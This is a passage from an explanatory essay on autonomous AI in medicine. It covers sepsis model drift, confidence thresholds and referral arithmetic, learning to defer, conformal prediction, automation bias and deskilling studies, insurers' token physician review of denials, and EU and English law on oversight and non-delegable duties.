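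Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had used a different definition of sepsis. The different definition explains part of the gap, so the 2021 result does not measure distribution shift alone. But the result is closer to what a hospital would want to know, which is whether the model finds patients the doctors have not yet noticed.

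The arrival of COVID-19 was a more obvious shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. It was nurses who noticed the change at Michigan, which switched the alerts off in April 2020 after they complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had canceled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

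Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and hospitals can now tune the model on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site.

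The new model's scores still meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert cutoff at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's cutoff, Michigan would have caught fewer cases.

### When to act and when to refer

A cutoff is also what makes a system abstain. The usual design has three steps:

1. The system reaches an answer and estimates *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong.
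2. It compares *p* with a threshold that somebody set in advance.
3. If *p* is below the threshold, the system acts. Otherwise it refers the case to a clinician.

Let *p* be the probability that the system's decision is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong decision would do, and *C* the burden of a referral, including the clinician's time and the patient's wait. Acting has an expected harm of *pH*, so the system should act only if *pH* < *C*. The threshold for *p* is therefore *C*/*H*.

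Suppose, with invented figures, that a referral costs $40 and that the software estimates a 2% chance of error for each of two renewals.

| | Skin cream | Blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the renewal is wrong (*H*) | $400 | $20,000 |
| Threshold (*C*/*H*) | 10% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm of acting at *p* = 2% | $8 | $400 |
| Decision | Renew | Refer |

Dollars are a crude measure of the harm from a stroke or a hemorrhage, but any common unit would work because only the ratio of *C* to *H* matters. Somebody still has to choose that ratio by judging how much harm justifies a clinician's time.

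The formula assumes the clinician always gets the case right. If she errs with probability *q*, a referral costs *C* + *qH*, and the system should act when *p* < *q* + *C*/*H*. If clinicians get 0.3% of blood thinner renewals wrong, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. The threshold also rises when referrals are slow. If patients wait so long that a referral costs $600, the threshold is at least 3%, and the software should renew the blood thinner despite a 2% chance of error. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives a company that understaffs its referral line a reason to refer fewer patients.

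None of this works unless *p*, the estimated chance of error, is roughly right. If the software estimates 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, it will renew the blood thinner, risking $200 of expected harm to save $40. By the rule of three, checking that the error rate is below a 0.2% threshold takes about 1,500 cases without an error.

### How good are the confidence estimates?

The easiest estimate to get from a language model is the confidence it states with its answer. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a threshold on stated confidence could pick out reliable answers. They showed eight openly available models 3,888 single images from brain scans and asked whether each showed a tumor or other gross abnormality. The images came from people treated for glioma, a brain cancer, and from healthy volunteers.

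For the cancer patients, no threshold gave any of the models a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less, even though the researchers searched for the best threshold after seeing the results. When they allowed 10% errors, Gemma-4-12B could have decided 24.4% of the images, and no other model could have decided more than 2.5%.

Gemma's confidence averaged 97% when it answered "tumor" and 90.5% when it answered "no tumor", and was almost the same whether that answer was right or wrong. Among the cancer patients, 70% of the images showed an abnormality, so the high-confidence "tumor" answers were right 83% of the time. Among the healthy volunteers, those answers were all wrong. In all eight models, the link between confidence and correctness reversed from one group to the other. A hospital that had tested the confidence threshold only on cancer patients would have drawn the wrong conclusion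 about how well it worked for healthy people.

These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers also took the correct answers from annotations based on several types of scan, so some abnormalities may not have been visible on the single image the model received. But studies of commercial models have found similar problems. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested three low- and mid-priced models on 78 skin cases. The models were overconfident, and their confidence was at most weakly related to how hard a case was.

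*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis. The instructions were to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, but most models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists had judged insufficient. Instructions that stressed caution reduced these premature diagnoses, but the models then declined many cases they should have diagnosed. The psychiatrists disagreed with each other about one note in ten, so no model could have matched them all.

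Developers have better signals than the confidence a model states. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite studies in which the probabilities a model computes internally, or a separate program trained to predict its errors, supported safer automation. Two other methods try to avoid relying on the model's own estimate.

### Learning to defer

Unlike a threshold on the machine's confidence, learning to defer takes account of how well the clinician would do on the same case. Developers collect past cases for which they have the machine's answer, a clinician's answer and the truth. They then train a second model, the router, to send each new case to whichever is likely to do better, while keeping a weighted total of errors and referrals as low as possible. Mathematicians have proved that, with enough data, some versions of this method converge on the routing rule with the lowest average total. The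 proof assumes that future cases resemble the past ones and that the machine and the clinicians perform as they did before, which may not hold after a software update or the arrival of a new radiologist.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tried the method on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was correct on 92.0% of the findings and the radiologists alone on 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the router could also send the image to a radiologist together with the AI's reading, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of the decisions going to a radiologist.

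The gain is large, but the study was small. The researchers had to pool the radiologists' readings into one composite reader, whereas a hospital has to send each case to an actual radiologist. The router also scored best when given only the finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and adding the image did not help. It had learned which findings to send to whom, but not how to recognise a difficult X-ray.

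### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of answers that is long enough to include the right one most of the time. For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. The hospital gathers cases with known answers that the developers did not use for training.
2. For each case, it records how implausible the model found the true answer.
3. It sets a cutoff that 90% of the true answers meet.
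4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis that meets the cutoff.

The software can then act when the list contains one diagnosis and refer the patient when it contains several. On average, at least 90% of the lists will include the correct diagnosis, even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces longer lists. The guarantee requires the new patients to be exchangeable with those in step 1, which roughly means that both groups could have come from the same pool in any order.

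The 90% is an average over all patients, and it does not apply to those the software decides alone. Suppose the only possible answers are "refer to an eye specialist" and "do not refer", and the software lists both for 500 of 1,000 patients. Those 500 lists cannot be wrong because they include every possible answer. If 100 lists miss the right answer, they must all belong to the other 500 patients, whom the software decides alone, so its error rate for them is 20%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the average also does not guarantee 90% for any particular group.

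The guarantee can fail even on average when the patient population changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of diagnoses is enough to break it. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which examines data from the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of lists containing the right answer clustered near the 90% target in validation but later ranged from 12% to 100%.

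*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models of kidney disease risk. On a different population, only 22% to 25% of the lists contained the right answer. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of those patients, so a rule of acting on single answers would have let them decide almost every case and get about three in four wrong. The study recommends tracking the share of lists that contain the right answer as an alarm for distribution shift. This is sensible but works only if somebody keeps finding out the true answers.

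### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

All these methods estimate uncertainty from past cases, so the estimate is least reliable for patients who differ most from those cases. Suppose retinal software trained on adults receives a photograph of a nine-year-old's retina. Children's retinas often have a harmless sheen, which may look like what the software learned to classify as damage. If so, the software would wrongly report damage, with high enough confidence to pass the threshold.

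Engineers can add a separate check that flags visibly unusual inputs, but it cannot detect a fact missing from the input, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. If a patient on a blood thinner has started to bleed and does not mention it, her answers look like everyone else's. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on 500 medical questions under increasing uncertainty and found that their accuracy fell but their confidence did not reflect the loss.

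A system can be uncertain because the case is ambiguous. Two drugs may suit a patient equally well, and the research may favor neither. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data would reduce it. For example, the training data may include few patients with a rare combination of diseases.

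The difference affects what should happen after a referral. A specialist may know a great deal about a patient who is unfamiliar to the software, so referring her can prevent an error. When the evidence supports two treatments equally, a doctor is no more likely than the software to pick the "right" one, and the reason to refer is that the patient may care which side effects she has to live with.

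### What prescribers want

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, build this distinction into three requirements for any system that prescribes on its own:

- **Calibrated thresholds.** The system has calibrated confidence, and it stops and refers a case when that confidence is too low.
- **Separate handling of the two kinds of uncertainty.** For an ambiguous case, the clinician sees the competing options. For an unfamiliar one, she sees the patient's data without a recommendation, because a baseless suggestion might sway her.
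- **A record of each decision.** The system exposes its reasoning and confidence for every prescription, so that others can audit it and assign responsibility.

In an online survey, 136 American clinicians who could prescribe answered questions about prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Three quarters were physicians and most of the others were nurse practitioners. The questions covered low- and high-risk drugs, new prescriptions and refills, and patients with and without complex medical problems. Support was 5% or less for every kind of new prescription and for refills of high-risk drugs. Support for refills of low-risk drugs was 23.5% for patients without complex problems and 14% for those with them.

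About two thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated threshold. This does not mean that they would permit it with one, because the question offered no way to reject AI prescribing altogether, so firm opponents probably chose the same answer. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that respondents did not broadly endorse autonomous prescribing, even with calibration.

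The respondents distinguished between the two kinds of uncertainty. For an ambiguous case, 71% wanted to see the competing options, but only 37% wanted to see them for an unfamiliar patient, and 47% wanted the clinical data alone. The survey tested the third requirement only indirectly, through questions about who would be responsible for an injury. Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey is evidence of what would make these clinicians more willing to accept such a system, but it cannot show that the three requirements would keep patients safe.

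LaRocco and colleagues also claim that a system that met their requirements would lose much of what "autonomy" usually means and would resemble "a heavily supervised decision-support tool". How true this is depends on how many cases the system refers. If Doctronic's software continued to escalate 28% of requests in its second phase, the other 72% would still reach the pharmacy before any physician had seen them, and the software would be fully autonomous for those patients. A record of its reasoning would help an auditor only afterwards.

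The claim fits Gemma's reading of brain scans much better. With a 10% limit on errors, Gemma would refer about three quarters of the cancer patients' images, and with a 5% limit it would refer all of them. The requirements therefore remove most of a system's autonomy when its confidence estimates are poor or its mistakes are very harmful, but much less when the estimates are good and the decision is a routine refill. They conflict with H.R. 238, a bill in the US Congress under which AI could qualify as a prescribing practitioner, if qualifying means that the system is left to judge its own limits.

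### Fixing the permitted cases in advance

People can also decide beforehand which cases a system may handle, by drug, age or condition, as Utah did with its drug list. LaRocco and colleagues consider this alternative because estimates of uncertainty may prove unstable in real clinics, but they argue that a system with the power to prescribe still needs a signal of uncertainty for each decision. They are right if the signal works, but a bad signal may be worse than none. Their own respondents rated an uncalibrated threshold as less safe than no threshold.

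A fixed limit has the advantage of not depending on the model's confidence, and an inspector can confirm that the program stayed within it. Zabolotnii and colleagues compare such a limit to the measurement range of an instrument, outside which nobody should trust the reading. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a router given only the type of finding did as well as any that was also given the image, which suggests that simple categories can provide much of the useful information.

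Epic advises hospitals to disregard its second sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if she has not had a complete blood count, because those scores vary too much. The rule is easy to follow, but in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, it excluded between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis, whom clinicians had to find without the model's help.

A fixed limit also misses dangerous cases inside the permitted group. A blood pressure tablet may be on the permitted list, but the list cannot show that this patient's kidneys have failed since her last test. Adding "stable patients only" would help, but someone would have to judge who is stable, which is the clinical decision the limit was supposed to make unnecessary. Limits can also become outdated. A rule that restricted the first sepsis model to adults in the hospital would have allowed its use on every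 hospitalised adult with COVID-19.

Fixed limits and confidence thresholds fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both, applying the limits first. Some errors will pass both checks, and clinicians will not routinely see them because the system does not refer those cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software reports as normal. Waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough, since people seldom report problems with medical devices.

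## Does review by a person make the decision safe?

No automatic check catches every error, so hospitals and regulators usually have a person review the decisions. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician approves each prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. This review protects the patient only if the physician can recognize a wrong renewal and stop it.

### What a reviewer needs

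Suppose the software recommends renewing a blood thinner for a woman who began taking an interacting drug last week. To catch the mistake, the reviewing physician needs time to read the case, the competence to recognize the interaction, and information beyond the software's summary, which may not mention the new drug. The physician also needs the authority to stop the renewal and must be able to use it without penalty. An employer that ranks physicians by cases cleared per hour effectively penalizes refusals but not approvals.

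If any one of these is missing, the renewal will probably go through. Most depend more on the employer than on the physician. The German doctors and nurses whom Mache and colleagues interviewed also thought that meaningful control required the right organizational conditions. They expected automation to shift work rather than remove it, because somebody would have to monitor and check what the system did.

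### Automation bias

Reviewers with enough time and training still tend to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured this bias in a randomized trial in Pakistan. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases each. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

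Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases where its advice was flawed.

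The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none. It also had no group that skipped the course, so the course may have helped somewhat. Half of the advice was wrong, far more than a doctor would get from a good system. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but a doctor who has seen the software be right 200 times in a row has less reason to check the next answer.

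An earlier experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* deliberately built up that trust. It gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

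Software can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag a problem. The same review describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. This matters for systems that flag some patients and pass the rest, because the reviewer is likely to look least carefully at the patients the software passed.

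There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians were evidently not simply copying the chatbot. But a comparison of all the notes cannot show what they did in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

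Better warnings may help. In a second trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The three models may be worse at detecting errors that language models make naturally than errors that researchers planted, because models from different companies share many mistakes.

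### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer has to stay good at a task that the software now mostly does. The best-known evidence that this is hard comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0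 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening program in January 2022, and the centers filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists, performing 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have searched faster, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long they spent looking. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it in the first period, though the difference could be chance. A loss of skill alone would not easily explain this drop, since the software was meant to catch what the doctors missed. The number of advanced adenomas,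 the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before that period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors found such polyps in more patients while using AI, but did not clearly keep the gain afterward. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies in which detection without AI also did not decline. That study took place at one center, and its team included developers of the software.

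Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may search less carefully while they can usually rely on the software, and become careful again once it is gone. If so, the effect would be strongest in reviewers, because they work with the software every day. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and two coauthors called their study hypothesis-generating, which also fairly describes the evidence so far.

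Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the word "deskilling". They argue that doctors who stop scanning every frame may redirect their attention to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the software fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. A hospital that counts on reviewers to catch errors needs to know how well they perform without the AI, and few hospitals would know this without such an audit.

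### Insurance denials and the 1.2-second review

Many American states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before denying it as medically unnecessary. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, met this requirement. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna covered each test. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

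At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50 reviews.

One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal such denials.

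Cigna (2023) replied that the software merely matches codes and is not AI. It said the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures and takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is denied. This limits the harm, and many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's rules. But the doctor's signature was still not a review. She had the authority and probably the competence to review the claims, but she had no time and no patient record, and the software's decision would have been the same without her.

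UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over how it decides when to stop paying for nursing facility care after a hospital stay. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need care. The families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates in place of doctors' judgment, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure is not the error rate for all denials. UnitedHealth says it uses the program to guide caregivers, not to decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

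The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate. If the report is right, the staff had time and access to the patient's records, which Cigna's doctors lacked, but could not depart much from the estimate without missing their target.

California responded to such practices with SB 1120, a law that took effect in January 2025. Under the law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its program only matches codes. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the file would break the law. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and a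 regulator would need the insurer's logs to determine whether a denial was careful or rushed.

In June 2026 the AMA went further and opposed autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physician review in coverage decisions. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind each denial, and it wants audits every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. Doctors have a financial interest in this dispute, since they may go unpaid when an insurer refuses a claim, but they also see the denials firsthand. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) cites an AMA survey in which 61% of physicians worried that AI was increasing denials. The demand for disclosure and audits is more useful than the demand for physician review, because physicians were already signing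 off on Cigna's denials.

### How European law treats token review

European law has tried to define when a person's involvement counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

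A company could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Europe's data protection authorities reject this in their guidelines, which require more than token involvement by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. By this standard, Cigna's batch approvals would probably have counted as solely automated.

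Two firms might also split a decision, with one producing a score and the other acting on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither firm would have owed her an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

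Under the judgment, how much difference a person made to the decision matters more than whether she took part. This suggests that a hospital's risk score could count as the decision if staff almost always follow it. The court did not say how often people must follow a score for it to count. The test also makes it hard to tell careful review from careless review when the software is accurate, because both kinds of reviewer will agree with the score nearly every time.

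Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions how much time reviewers should have or protects them from productivity targets.

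Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind makers of AI medical devices.

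### Before, after or by sample

The timing of a review determines which errors it can prevent.

| When a person looks | What she can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | Stop an error from reaching the patient | Every patient waits, and approval can become a habit |
| Soon afterwards, in every case | Reverse a decision before it does much harm | Too late if the harm is immediate |
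| Later, in a sample | Find a recurring fault and have the software corrected | Does nothing for patients outside the sample, and easily misses rare errors |

Delayed review suits decisions that someone can undo. At the health company Alan, a doctor must rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. Alan excludes high-risk conversations, which makes sense because 15 minutes is too long for a patient having a stroke. In the second phase of Doctronic's pilot, physicians review every prescription renewal after it has gone out. If they review it the same day, they can usually reach the patient before a blood pressure tablet harms her, but a review at the end of the month mainly protects later patients.

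Google tested a form of review in which a physician approves the decision without first interviewing the patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a version of the chatbot AMIE interviewed actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It wrote a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician later read these and the transcript, made any edits she wanted, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians did AMIE's job under the same restrictions. The reviewers did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had written the draft.

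The reviewers approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. They spent about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study took for a full consultation by text. However, independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When less experienced physicians wrote the draft, edits improved the diagnoses in 12 cases.

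Review helped more when the first draft was weaker, which fits the wider finding that people add least to a machine that outperforms them. The reviewers did correct details AMIE had invented, and they often added a missing test or a warning to seek urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that some edits served purposes the independent physicians did not have in mind, such as billing. In interviews, the reviewers described the work as demanding and wanted a way to question the patient themselves, which would have given them information AMIE did not have. Without it, they could mostly only reconsider the same transcript.

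### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who cannot prevent an error may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest the failure can absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

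One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, but Elish draws attention to the design, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency. A physician who has approved 5,000 sound prescription renewals and then misses a dangerous one would be in a similar position.

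The idea does not excuse every reviewer. A physician who has the full record and enough time but ignores a clear warning about bleeding is at fault. Blame is misplaced when a reviewer could not realistically have caught the error, because she had 1.2 seconds to decide or because the software had left out the decisive fact. Misplaced blame is also bad for safety, because if a hospital closes its inquiry by disciplining the physician, the software will present the next reviewer with the same error.

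### When review adds safety

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If the machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but changes a share *s* of the machine's right answers to wrong ones, then review reduces errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*.

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more than she introduces. Suppose the machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and she corrects half of those errors. She must then spoil fewer than ten of the 980 right answers, or about 1%. If an update reduces the machine's errors to two in 1,000 and she still corrects half, she fixes only one, so she must leave virtually every right answer unchanged. A reviewer who made an older system safer can therefore make its successor worse without changing how she works. She can introduce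 more errors than she corrects and still make decisions safer if the ones she corrects are more serious.

Review by a person has the best results when the reviewer can get information the machine lacks, for example by telephoning the patient, reading a specialist's letter that the software never received, or examining a lump. Results are also good when an error is easy to see once someone looks, such as a prescription in another patient's name. They are poor when the reviewer gets only the machine's conclusion and a fluent explanation for it, because checking the conclusion then takes about as much work as deciding the case from scratch.

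A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch the software's errors and how often they block sound decisions. To measure the first, it could add invented cases with known errors to the queue, count how many the reviewers stop, and remove the cases before they reach a pharmacy. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. Measuring only how often reviewers disagree with the software is not enough, because a low rate may mean good software or inattentive reviewers. If reviewers stop most of the invented cases and rarely block a sound decision, the review is protecting patients. If they approve nearly all of the invented cases, the hospital is running an autonomous system even though a doctor signs off on its decisions, and it needs the evidence that an autonomous system would require.

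## Which obligations cannot be handed to a machine?

Besides making a correct decision, a doctor owes it to a patient to ask for consent, explain her reasons, admit mistakes and stay with the patient when treatment fails. Software can already do some of this work, so a hospital that lets software make the decision has to settle which of these other duties it can also hand over.

| Who can perform it | Duty |
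|---|---|
| Software, if the patient can reach a person | Obtaining consent; fitting treatment to the patient's values |
| An institution, in place of the individual doctor | Deciding whether to delegate; setting limits; telling the patient about an error |
| A person | Giving reasons and answering for them; loyalty where interests conflict; staying with the patient when treatment fails |

The sorting is rough, because nearly every duty includes some work that software can do.

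### The work and the duty

Under English law, the holder of some duties stays responsible for their performance even when someone else carries out the work. The leading case on these **non-delegable duties** is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard came from an independent contractor, and a client is not usually liable for a contractor's negligence. The court held that the council responsible for the school owed the girl a non-delegable duty, so it could hire someone to teach the lesson but was still responsible for how carefully they taught it.

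Leaving aside cases about dangerous work and hazards on highways, Lord Sumption found five features that such duties share:

1. The injured person is especially vulnerable or dependent, as patients and children are.
2. An existing relationship places her in the defendant's care, and the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect her.
3. She has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
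4. The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty to a third party, who takes over her care for that purpose.
5. The third party was negligent in that very function, and not in some side matter.

A hospital patient fits the first three features closely, and Lord Sumption endorsed a 1951 opinion that a hospital answers for whomever it chooses to treat the patients it accepts. Software fits the last two badly because it is not a third party in law and cannot be negligent. A court would have to ask whether the company that built it or the hospital that chose it had been careless. If both took reasonable care and the software still made a rare serious error, nobody would have broken the duty, because the duty is to ensure care, not to guarantee a good result.

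The duty also depends on what the institution undertook to do. The UK Supreme Court approved an earlier decision that a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the hospital was not treating the patient. A clinic that uses software to treat its own patients is therefore in a different position from one that only recommends an app.

The judgment also quotes a 1938 ruling about an employer's duty to keep workers safe. An employer who lacks the technical knowledge the work needs must appoint someone who has it, and remains responsible even if he chose well. This answers part of Millar and Kerr's argument that a professional should give way to a better machine. A hospital might have to give a decision to whoever or whatever makes it best, and still be responsible for how it is made.

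### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that some decisions should stay with people however well computers made them. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions, and he was startled by how deeply people became involved with it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions and may sometimes get them right. But he objected that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*). According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he distinguished deciding, which is calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment and can draw on emotion.

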